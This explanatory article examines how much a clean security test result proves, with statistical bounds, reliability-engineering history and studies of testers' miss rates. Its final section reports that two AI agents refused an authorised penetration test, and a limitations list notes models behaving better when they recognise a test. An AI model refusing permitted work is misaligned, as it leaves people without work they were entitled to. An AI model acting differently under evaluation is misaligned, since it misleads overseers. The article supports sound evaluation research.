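# How many independent security tests are enough to trust a clean result?

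## What does a security test that finds nothing tell us?

A security test is an attempt, with the owner's permission, to make a system do something it should prevent, such as opening an account without the password or, for an AI model, giving instructions for a nerve agent. Testers look for flaws, which are weaknesses that let an attacker do such things. A campaign is one complete attempt by a team or an automated system. It has a clean result if it finds no flaw of the kind the testers were looking for.

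Clean results matter because people act on them, as when a bank opens its new app to customers or a developer releases a model. Finding a flaw shows that the system has one, but a clean result depends on both how secure the system is and how well the testers searched, and it takes some work to separate the two.

### The kinds of test

In a penetration test, skilled people attack a defined target for a fixed period and give the owner a list of the weaknesses they found. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares this to a health check, which can detect high blood pressure before it does harm. A penetration test is also limited in a similar way, since a normal blood pressure reading rules out very little else. Automated scanners check a system for known weaknesses and can run far more often, but the NCSC says in *Vulnerability scanning tools and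 services* that they cannot match the breadth or depth of manual testing.

A red team acts as an adversary. The colour comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the US National Security Agency, which began using it for computer security in the 1980s. A cyber red team may send phishing emails to staff or try to get into the building, and it reports to the owner how an intruder could reach a particular goal. The term is looser for AI models. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, testers usually get a list of things the model must not do and try prompt after prompt to make it do them. The outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack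 they make and whether the model has access to tools (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. It brings in people the owner would never have thought to hire, but the owner hears only from those who succeed, so a year without reports may mean that the system is sound or that the offer is too small to interest anyone. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) argues that all such evidence depends on incentive, because a system that nobody has reason to attack may only look secure. Its example is the iPhone. For several years, hackers produced a new jailbreak (a way around the phone's restrictions) within a few weeks of each release, despite Apple's heavy investment in defences, because a large market for jailbreaks paid for the effort.

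Another kind of test is automated attack search, in which a program generates many inputs and checks whether any of them cause a failure. For ordinary software, the main technique is fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed or random data until it crashes. For language models, a search program may rewrite a forbidden request over hundreds of steps until the model complies. Automated search gives the owner many attempts and an exact count of them, but it only finds failures that a machine can recognise.

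### Presence and absence

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". This applies to security tests because calling a system secure means claiming that every attack on it fails, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Even after a thousand failed attacks, the next one could succeed and refute that claim. CSET likewise says that red-teaming can prove that an AI model has a vulnerability but cannot guarantee that it has none.

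The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra allowed an exception to this claim in the same text where he made it. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible inputs, which a machine could try in an afternoon. But a twenty-word prompt from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>80</sup> possible forms, so the exception is of no practical use for language models.

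A clean result has three possible explanations: there is no flaw, there is one but the test did not reach it, or the test reached it but nobody recognised it.

The most familiar reason a security test misses a flaw is that the test never reaches it. Böhme reports an example from Suricata, an open-source program that monitors networks for intruders. Years of fuzzing never produced the input needed to expose a one-line division by zero, which could have let an attacker knock the program out of service. Someone eventually found it by auditing the code by hand.

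A test can also trigger a flaw but fail to recognise it, a problem that gets less attention. A fuzzer relies on a companion program, the sanitizer, to detect memory errors, so if the sanitizer has a bug, the fuzzer can trigger a real flaw without reporting it. Tests of AI models similarly rely on a judge, human or automated, to decide whether a response counts as a successful attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out how a judge's errors affect the measured success rate. If a judge catches six in ten harmful answers and never raises a false alarm, a true success rate of 5 percent will be measured, on average, as 3 percent. If only one attack in a campaign succeeded, there is a 40 percent chance that the judge missed it and the campaign ended with a clean result.

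Sometimes testers trigger a flaw but miss it because nobody thinks to check for it. In 2018 Google added a tool called Markup to its Android phones for cropping pictures. The tool hid the cropped part without deleting it, so a shared photo of a credit card could still contain the number after the user had cropped it out. Security researchers noticed the flaw in 2023. By then, everyone who had cropped a picture with Markup, including testers, had triggered it.

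A clean result looks the same in all of these cases. To tell them apart, we need to know something about the testers, above all how often they find flaws planted to test them.

### What the result covers

Suppose a retailer hires a team to test a new customer-service chatbot. The contract sets the scope of the test as the language model. The testers' access is the same chat window that any customer gets. A threat model is a description of the attackers a system has to withstand, including their access, skill and resources. Here, the retailer is worried about outsiders with ordinary skills and two weeks to spare. The team tries to make the chatbot reveal another customer's address and fails.

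This clean result covers attacks that such people might type into the chat window. It does not cover someone who hides an instruction in a product review, which the chatbot then reads when a customer asks about the product. It also does not cover the order database, whose own interface may give addresses to anyone who sends the right request, an employee who can edit the chatbot's instructions, or a professional gang with six months to attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) objects to testing only the AI part or only the software part for this reason. Attackers use the weakest part of a system, whether or not the test contract covers it, and parts that are each secure can still be vulnerable when combined.

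Even a mathematical proof of security covers only the threats it models. In 2013 researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, keeps secrets from leaking between programs; the wider verification effort took 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. It reveals secrets through small differences in timing, which the proof did not cover. Similarly, the designers of DFC, a candidate in the 1990s competition for a new US encryption standard, had proved it secure against certain attacks. *Status Report on the First Round*, by the US standards agency NIST, describes how other researchers attacked reduced versions of DFC using methods outside the scope of those proofs.

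Some studies claim security without specifying an attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 12 studies that derive encryption keys from biological material and found that none of their 24 security claims was fully supported. Several of the studies cited passing a set of randomness tests as evidence of strength, but output that looks random can still be easy for an attacker to reproduce.

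### No flaw, or a low rate?

People use "the system passed" to mean either that no flaw exists or that attacks from a stated source succeed at less than a stated rate. No feasible number of tests can establish the first claim for a complex system, but a clean result can directly support the second, with a numerical limit on the success rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully and the requests behave like independent draws, its true rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind is below 0.57 percent, about one in 174, at 95 percent confidence.

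The bound applies only to requests of the kind tested. If the test prompts almost never touch a weakness that real attackers use nearly every time, the bound will be correct but won't help the owner. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, though, and Kaur could find no large public collection of real attack traffic, so it is unknown how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

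Dijkstra's asymmetry applies to the claim that a system has no flaws, and it can disappear when the question is about rates. Suppose we want to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time or 0.5 percent. At 1 percent, 520 prompts would produce about five harmful answers. Getting only one would therefore be evidence for the lower rate, and getting zero would be stronger evidence. If that one failure can be reproduced, it also proves that the model can give the harmful answer, which no number of clean results could have disproved.

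### Queries, runs and campaigns

Security testers can calculate a rate per query, per run or per campaign. A query is one input and the system's response. A run is one execution of an attack procedure from a fresh start, such as one conversation or one automated search of 500 steps. A campaign is the whole attempt and may contain many runs.

The number of tries allowed per request can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two ways to attack Llama 2, an older model from Meta, in which one method scored 89 percent and the other 31 percent. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each forbidden request and needed only one success, while the other was scored on a single response per request. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could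 not show which method was better.

Published safety results can be ambiguous in the same way. The document Anthropic issued with its Claude 2 model reported a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the document does not give the number that were harmful. As Kaur notes, users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful.

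If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the answer before it, and none succeeds, Kaur counts this as one trial. Attempts count as separate trials only if the chance of success in each doesn't depend on what happened in the others, and here each prompt after the first depends on the earlier answers. If the expert began with a wrong idea of how the model's defences work, or does not speak the language in which they are weak, that affects all hundred prompts. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting each prompt as a trial would overstate the number of trials a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

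The expert's one campaign can still be stronger evidence than thousands of fixed prompts, if campaigns of its kind usually succeed against flawed systems and seldom against sound ones. With figures that Kaur made up for illustration, it is worth about 4,400 prompts.

### Can anyone test a claim of security?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, presents the sceptical view in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He observes that security concerns an open-ended future. The claim that someone will guess a six-character password, for example, is confirmed if it happens, but it is not refuted if it hasn't happened yet, because the password may be guessed tomorrow. Herley mentions that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and that this does not refute the claim.

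One successful attack can refute the claim that a system is secure, but no observation can confirm it. No observation can therefore refute the claim that a system is insecure. Herley concludes that claims about necessary precautions can't be refuted either. To refute "you are not secure unless you do X", someone would have to observe that a system is secure without X, which is impossible. Precautions therefore pile up, because new attacks can be grounds for adding one but no experience can show that one is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the number of tests. If someone insists that three clean campaigns are too few for safety, no number of further clean campaigns could prove them wrong.

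Others think that a clean result can support a limited claim, and that the strength of this support can be calculated. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, describes an early attempt. Researchers from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had students try to break into a computer system and measured the effort it took. The times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. If so, a one-hour attempt against an equally weak system would find nothing almost four times in five, and a twelve-hour attempt one time in twenty, so one can calculate how much more weight the longer clean result deserves. Böhme applied the idea to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), where he argued, against Dijkstra, that testing can show bugs to be absent "with a certain likelihood". He estimates the chance that the fuzzer's next input will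 reveal any new behaviour, which is an upper limit on the chance that it will reveal a new vulnerability. In 2024 he also argued that one must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large software system. The two positions are compatible because the limit applies only to the next input from that fuzzer, not to what a clever person with a different method might find.

Herley's argument does not really apply to claims this limited, as he says himself. A claim becomes testable once it specifies an interval, or the conditions under which a given observation would count against it. A claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" fails this test because any attacker who fails can be called insufficiently motivated. But a team could disprove the claim that "no team of four with ordinary customer access will extract an address within two weeks" by extracting one in that time. If no team does,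 the claim is true for the teams that tried.

A more practical objection concerns the calculations themselves. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that a fuzzer running for 300 hours without finding anything provides little or no evidence about what remains. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. This method is hard to apply to software because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the samples must be statistically independent, which a program's outputs are not. Kaur's bounds also rest on approximately independent trials. This objection is harder to answer than Herley's because it still applies when the claim is narrowed. Any figure for what several clean campaigns prove depends on how well we can justify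 treating them as independent.

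## How much do one, three or ten clean campaigns prove?

Clean results from several teams that attack a system separately are better evidence than a clean result from one team, and we can calculate how much better. The calculation is simplest when the campaigns are independent, meaning that if a flaw exists, one team missing it does not make another team more likely to miss it. Real teams tend to share tools and habits, so they may miss the same flaws, and the figures below are usually the most that a given number of clean results can prove.

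### The chance that every campaign misses

The detection probability, q, is the chance that one campaign finds a flaw of the stated kind if one exists. It misses the flaw with probability 1 − q. Two independent campaigns both miss it with probability (1 − q) × (1 − q), and n independent campaigns all miss it with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot has a flaw that lets a customer extract someone else's address, and the kind of team the retailer hired has a 50 percent chance of finding it. One team will miss it 50 percent of the time, three teams will all miss it 12.5 percent of the time, and ten teams will all miss it about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the flaw is obscure and each team has only a 10 percent chance of finding it, ten teams will all miss it more than a third of the time.

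| Detection probability (q) | One campaign misses | Three all miss | Ten all miss | Campaigns needed to bring this to 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.8% | under 0.001% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 34% | 2.8% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 35% | 29 |

When q is small, the number of campaigns in the last column is roughly 3 divided by q, so halving q doubles the number the owner has to pay for. One campaign by a good team can replace many by weaker teams. A campaign with a q of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of missing the flaw, and matching that takes about fifteen campaigns with a q of 0.1.

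The 5 percent in the table is the chance of a clean record if the system has a flaw. The chance that a system with a clean record has a flaw also depends on how likely a flaw was before anyone tested.

The value of q also differs from flaw to flaw. A team may find a missing password check nine times in ten and a subtle timing leak one time in fifty. Ten clean campaigns by such teams almost rule out the missing check, but if the timing leak exists, all ten would miss it 82 percent of the time.

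### The highest success rate that fits the results

Nobody knows q for a flaw that nobody has found, but the clean results limit how often campaigns of this kind can break this system. If they succeeded 63 percent of the time, three in a row would fail only about 5 percent of the time, and a higher success rate would make three clean results even less likely. Statisticians call 63 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate after three clean campaigns. For n clean campaigns, we find the bound by solving (1 − q)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 for q, which gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

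| Clean campaigns (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

One clean campaign rules out very little. A system that 19 out of 20 equally capable teams would break still has a 5 percent chance of surviving the one team that tests it. Even ten clean campaigns are compatible with a system that a quarter of such teams would break.

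The last column is a shortcut from medicine, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published in 1983. If none of n patients suffers a complication, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, and stated it for more than 30 patients. It works because 0.05 is very close to e<sup>−3</sup>, so the exact bound is close to 1 − e<sup>−3/n</sup>, which is nearly 3/n when 3/n is small. For one to ten campaigns, 3/n is too large. The rule gives a probability of 300 percent after one clean campaign, which is meaningless, and 100 percent after three, which would mean that we had learned nothing. Few owners can afford 30 campaigns, so they should use the exact formula.

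A low success rate can mean that the system is sound or that the testers are weak. Ten clean campaigns by beginners give the same 26 percent bound as ten by leading experts, although the experts' failure is much better evidence that the system is sound. The bound applies only to future campaigns by similar testers. To draw a conclusion about the system itself, we need to know how often the same testers find planted flaws.

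### How likely was a flaw to begin with?

We also can't tell from the upper bound how likely the system is to have a flaw. For that we need a prior, which is the probability we gave to a flaw before the tests. We then use Bayes' rule and multiply the prior odds of a flaw by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the results if the system is flawed divided by their chance if it is sound. If we assume for now that a sound system always produces a clean result, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

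With a q of 0.5, five clean campaigns have a likelihood ratio of 1/32. If the starting chance of a flaw was 50 percent, the odds go from 1:1 to 1:32, which is a 3 percent chance. If the starting chance was 90 percent, the odds go from 9:1 to 9:32, which is still a 22 percent chance.

| Clean campaigns | q = 0.5, starting at 50% | q = 0.5, starting at 90% | q = 0.1, starting at 50% | q = 0.1, starting at 90% |
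|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 82% | 47% | 89% |
| 3 | 11% | 53% | 42% | 87% |
| 5 | 3% | 22% | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 26% | 76% |

An owner who found serious flaws in nine of the last ten releases has good reason to start with a near 90 percent chance that the new release has one too. After three clean campaigns with a q of 0.5, the owner should still think a flaw is more likely than not. With a q of 0.1, even ten clean campaigns lower the chance only to about 76 percent.

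The very low figures in the bottom row are less trustworthy than they look, because they assume we know q exactly. Suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of being sound, a 25 percent chance of having an easy flaw that each team finds 80 percent of the time, and a 25 percent chance of having a hard flaw that each team finds 10 percent of the time. Five clean campaigns practically rule out the easy flaw, but the overall chance of a flaw only falls from 50 to 23 percent, because the teams would probably have missed the hard one. Five more clean campaigns bring it down to 15 percent. Someone who used the average q of 45 percent would calculate a chance of about 5 percent after five campaigns and 0.3 percent after ten.

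In this example, the first few campaigns provide most of the benefit. After that, almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the teams can find the hard flaw, and hiring more teams like them resolves that doubt slowly.

### When acceptable systems also fail

So far we have assumed that a sound system never fails a test. This is unrealistic for language models, since even a model that its owner considers acceptable may occasionally give a harmful answer. The preprint that Kaur published in July 2026 deals with this case by using two probabilities. The chance that a campaign succeeds against a model whose risk is too high is q<sub>1</sub>, and the chance that it succeeds against a model whose risk is acceptable is q<sub>0</sub>. The likelihood ratio of n independent clean campaigns is then

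[(1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>.

If q<sub>0</sub> is zero, this is the same as the earlier formula.

In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against unacceptable models and 10 percent of the time against acceptable ones. An unacceptable model has a 10 percent chance of a clean result and an acceptable model has a 90 percent chance, so a clean result divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine. Two clean results divide them by 81, and three by 729.

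If the campaign also succeeds against acceptable models 85 percent of the time, a clean result is unusual for any model. Its chance is 10 percent if the model is unacceptable and 15 percent if it is acceptable, so a clean result divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by only 1.5. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. Five clean campaigns of this kind provide 2.92 bits, less than the 3.17 bits from a single clean campaign with success rates of 90 percent against unacceptable models and 10 percent against acceptable ones. If both rates are 90 percent, clean results provide no evidence. A red team that breaks nearly every model it attacks may be very skilled, but we can't interpret its rare failures from its overall success rate alone.

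Kaur's campaign rates are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If q<sub>1</sub> were 0.6 instead of 0.9, with q<sub>0</sub> still at 0.1, three clean campaigns would divide the odds by about 11 instead of 729. An owner who guesses that a team is very good can therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

### Harms too rare for a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, and even an unacceptable model usually has only a small chance of answering any one of them harmfully. Suppose one harmful answer per thousand prompts is unacceptable and half that rate is acceptable. A model at the unacceptable rate would still answer all 520 AdvBench prompts harmlessly 59 percent of the time. In Kaur's calculation, a clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds of unacceptable risk by 0.77, so a 50 percent chance of unacceptable risk falls to about 44 percent. If the rates were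 1 percent and 0.5 percent instead, the same result would lower that 50 percent chance to about 7 percent.

The number of clean prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. Halving the odds that harm occurs at a given rate, rather than at half that rate, takes 138 clean prompts if the given rate is 1 percent, 1,386 if it is 0.1 percent and 138,629 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the largest feasible benchmark, which is too few to halve the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. To cut the odds tenfold, the limit is about one in 22,000.

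These limits depend on the assumed number of trials. With a million trials they would be ten times lower, and an automated test of a cheap model might well run that many. Scoring also matters, because a judge that counts borderline answers as harmful will measure a higher rate. That can make a category of harm common enough for a benchmark to detect, though the result then applies to the wider category. Kaur does not claim that requests about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons fall below the limit, because their true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. If a harm does fall below it, a longer list of prompts won't help, and the developer needs another kind of evidence.

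A single harmful answer provides more evidence than a clean result when harm is rare. If we again compare a rate with half that rate, using 520 prompts, this is true when the higher rate is below about one in 750. At one in 10,000, the harmful answer provides 26 times as many bits of evidence, because a clean result would be very likely at either rate.

Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and states several limitations, most of which concern the numbers that go into it:

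- To measure q<sub>1</sub>, testers need a positive control, here a model known to have the dangerous capability. They have to assume that attacking it is like attacking the real target.
- It is harder still to measure q<sub>0</sub>, because this requires knowing how often a campaign succeeds against a model that really is acceptable. If testers can show that q<sub>0</sub> is no higher than some value, they can use that value and obtain a cautious estimate of the evidence.
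- If the target recognises a test and behaves better during it, clean results are worth less than the formula suggests.
- The preprint's audit of eight public benchmarks uses assumed harm rates, since published estimates are scarce. It also puts different kinds of test on one scale, including XSTest, where 250 prompts measure whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.
- The limits on benchmarks may not hold for a search that adapts its prompts to the model's answers, which Kaur calls the most important open question about the results.

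The formula is useful even without precise values because it shows what an owner has to find out before a clean result can provide strong evidence. The change in the odds that the owner needs depends on how harmful it would be to release an unsafe model compared with delaying a safe one.

### What engineers can learn from software that does not fail

Engineers who worked on aircraft controls and nuclear reactors faced a similar problem decades earlier. They wanted to know how reliable a program was if it had run for a long time without failing.

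NASA researchers Butler and Finelli started from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a program fails on each input with probability p, it fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. They considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait an average of 114 years.

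Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. For six programs from an earlier experiment, they estimated that the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. They found an exception for slow systems. If a program receives only one input a month in use, and testers can run ten inputs a second, the expected test time is 16 days. Testing can therefore support a strong claim about reliability if it covers far more inputs than the system will receive in use. This isn't possible for aircraft controls, which process at least ten inputs a second.

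According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for at least another t hours, if we know nothing else about it. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is 50 percent, but the chance of another ten thousand is only one in eleven. To expect a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, an engineer must have more or less believed in the million before the test. Most of the confidence then comes from that prior belief, and the engineer needs good reasons for it, such as experience with very similar systems.

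If we start by treating every campaign success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then after n clean campaigns, the chance that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After ten clean test campaigns, a system has a 52 percent chance of withstanding ten more attackers of the same ability, and a 10 percent chance of withstanding a hundred.

This may be too pessimistic, because the starting assumption, or prior, rules out the possibility that such attackers can never break the system. If we give that possibility a 50 percent chance and spread the other 50 percent evenly over all success rates, ten clean campaigns leave a 92 percent chance of withstanding the hundred attackers. The two calculations use the same test results and differ only in the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that when an event has never occurred, different priors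 meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. It recommends using whatever information is available to choose the prior, and being candid about the uncertainty instead of trying to be conservative. For an owner with three or ten clean campaigns, the record of similar systems may matter as much as the tests.

Often testing does find a problem, and the owner fixes it and tests again. Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied this situation in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after one of them took part in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software was supposed to fail in fewer than one emergency in a thousand. The power company had a simulator that could generate realistic emergencies, and if the software handled 4,603 of them without a failure, that would establish with 99 percent confidence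 that it met the requirement.

Littlewood and Wright objected that fixing a fault and restarting the same test ignores the evidence from the failure. Someone who keeps repeating the test will eventually get a clean run even from software that is not good enough. They calculated that if the software failed on the first emergency, the repaired version should handle another 6,634 without failing. After a failure on the 1,000th, it should handle another 5,635, which is still more than the original test required. If the failure came at the very end of the test, 2,033 more would be enough, because the long clean run before it also counts as evidence.

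Littlewood and Wright preferred a stricter rule based on the chance of surviving a stated number of future emergencies, under which every failure makes the next test longer. Neither rule gives credit for the repair, which is cautious, but both also leave out the possibility that a bad repair makes the software worse. Littlewood and Wright saw no easy way to model that.

Suppose an owner would have been satisfied with five clean campaigns, which put the upper bound at 45 percent, but one campaign finds a flaw. If we give no credit for the repair, it takes nine campaigns in total, eight of them clean, to get the bound at least that low. A single clean retest shows, at best, that the repair stopped the attack the testers already knew about.

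### Attackers choose their inputs

In *On measurement of operational security* (1994), Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues proposed applying these ideas to security by treating a breach like a failure. One could then measure how often breaches occur, or the chance that a system completes a particular task without one. They acknowledged that the analogy raised questions that needed experiments, and ran a small pilot to see whether collecting the data was feasible.

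The main difficulty is that attackers choose their inputs. The reactor test was meaningful because the simulator produced each kind of emergency about as often as it would occur in reality. If the software fails in only one emergency in a million, that emergency will probably never happen. But an attacker who knows which input causes a failure can send it every time.

A login page that still accepts a forgotten maintenance password may handle millions of ordinary logins correctly, and a reliability engineer would rightly conclude that failures are extremely rare. But once someone finds the password in an old manual, it lets them in every time, even though the software hasn't changed. If the password spreads online, many other people can get in too, so a long period without breaches is a poor guide to the next month.

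Counting campaigns instead of inputs partly solves this problem, because testers, like attackers, choose their inputs and look for ones that work. But the testers then have to resemble the attackers, just as the simulated emergencies had to resemble real ones.

The number of attackers also matters, because often only one needs to succeed. If a hundred attackers work independently and each has a 1 percent chance of breaking in, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. To show with 95 percent confidence that each attacker's chance is no higher than 1 percent, the owner would need 299 clean campaigns.

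## How often does a competent team miss a flaw that is there?

The number of clean campaigns an owner needs depends on q, the chance that one campaign finds a flaw that exists. Researchers measure q by having testers attack a target with known flaws, known either because someone planted them or because many testers searched the same target and pooled their findings. Measured values of q range from a few percent to more than 90 percent, partly because researchers count different things as a find.

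### One flaw or any flaw

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Each had a student account, four days of access and up to ten hours of working time.

All ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a machine, so every test correctly showed that the network was insecure. But each tester missed most of the individual flaws. Together they found 49, and each found between three and 13. Most of the 49 appeared in only one or two reports.

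The professionals filed 69 valid reports, so on average each had about a 14 percent chance of finding any given flaw on the list. Two flaws raise this average. Eight people found a Windows machine that anyone could control through a web page, and six broke into the management page of a Dell server. The average for the other 47 flaws is about 12 percent.

Even 12 percent is probably too high for a search of this length, because the list leaves out any flaw that all ten people missed. Lin and colleagues know of at least one such flaw, on an older Dell server. It had the same weakness as the one that six people broke into, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open the page, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS, a command-line AI agent that Lin and colleagues built, set its download tool to ignore the encryption problem and got in. Most penetration tests last one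 to two weeks, though, so an ordinary one would probably find more than these ten-hour tests did.

A campaign's chance of finding something also depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose a tester has a 14 percent chance of finding each of 49 flaws, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The tester will miss all 49 less than one time in a thousand. If the owner repairs all but five, the chance of a clean result rises to 47 percent, and with one flaw left it is 86 percent. A clean result is therefore good evidence that a system is not full of flaws, but much weaker evidence that it has none. After a long series of repairs, clean results are likely even if one serious flaw remains.

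### Methods that hardly overlap

Testers who use different methods can produce very different lists of flaws. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner studied nine versions of a small community website, each built by a different professional programming team to the same specification in 30 hours. Finifter read the source code of all nine, taking between 99 and 256 minutes per version. He and Wagner then attacked each site with Burp Suite, a commercial scanner that works without seeing the code.

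Finifter found 71 flaws and the scanner found 39. Together they found 91 different flaws, and only 19 were on both lists. We can use each list to check the other. Finifter found 49 percent of the flaws on the scanner's list, and the scanner found 27 percent of the flaws on his.

Of the 19 flaws that both Finifter and the scanner found, 18 were on one site. Its programmers had left out all protection against cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. On the other eight sites, the scanner found 18 flaws and Finifter found 41, but only one flaw was on both lists. On one of those eight, Finifter found five flaws and the scanner found none, so an owner who had used only the scanner would have had a clean result.

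*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four techniques on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Analysts ran 131 written test cases based on a security standard. Separately, 62 graduate students each spent three hours attacking the system however they liked. The other two techniques were scanners that test the running system and programs that search its source code for suspicious patterns.

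| Technique | Flaws found | Flaws no other technique found | More severe flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written test cases | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Free exploration by students | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Scanners | 23 | 13 | 17 |
| Source code analysis | 823 | 822 | 142 |

Error messages that revealed the system's internal details were the only flaw that all four techniques found, and the only one that source code analysis shared with any other technique. Source code analysis produced by far the longest list of flaws, yet it missed more than 99 percent of the roughly 210 different flaws that the other three found between them.

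The students' findings overlapped more with the 37 flaws from the test cases. The published totals imply that the 62 students together found between 23 and 26 of those flaws, or about two thirds. But they filed only 484 reports in total, including duplicates and mistakes, so the average student found at most about 4 percent of the 185 flaws on the students' final list.

Some of these differences come from how the researchers counted flaws and set up the tools. Of the 823 flaws from source code analysis, 233 were functions that did not properly restrict which requests they accepted, mostly because the programmers had left out the same setting. Someone else might count those as one flaw. The scanners started from only six of the test cases, because one scanner crashed on longer recordings. When two techniques find few of the same flaws, they may therefore have searched different parts of the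 system, or one may have missed flaws in a part it searched.

### Why testers miss

Finifter and Wagner examined the 20 flaws that the scanner found and Finifter did not. Eight were in framework code (ready-made components that the programmers had built on), which he had not set out to read. For another eight, he had found a similar flaw elsewhere on the same site, so he knew how to recognise them but overlooked them. The other four may have been beyond his knowledge. A wider scope would have helped with the first eight and a second look with the next eight, but neither would necessarily have helped with the last four.

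Lin and colleagues saw similar lapses. One of their best performers noted a vulnerable directory server, which other participants reported, but never went back to it. ARTEMIS, by contrast, tended to report a flaw immediately and move on. On the Windows machine, it reported minor configuration mistakes but missed a way to take control. That attack required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS also struggled to do.

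Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints to find out whether it lacked the skill or had just not looked in the right place. They chose four flaws that people had found and it had missed, and let it try each one at five levels of hint, for up to two hours a try. It found the target in eight of the 20 trials, and found each flaw at least once. It could therefore carry out these attacks, but usually needed someone to point it towards them. In an experiment on code review, a warning from researchers also helped many developers spot a missing input check, but 60 still could not.

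Some AI agents report no flaws because they never properly start the test. Lin and colleagues also tried agents that other developers had built. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while mapping the network, so all three reported no flaws in a network where every professional had gained control of a machine. Codex, another agent, ended its test in under 20 minutes. It did find flaws, but on a more secure network it might have reported none after an equally short test. Anyone who receives a clean result from an automated tool should check the log to confirm that the tool attacked the system.

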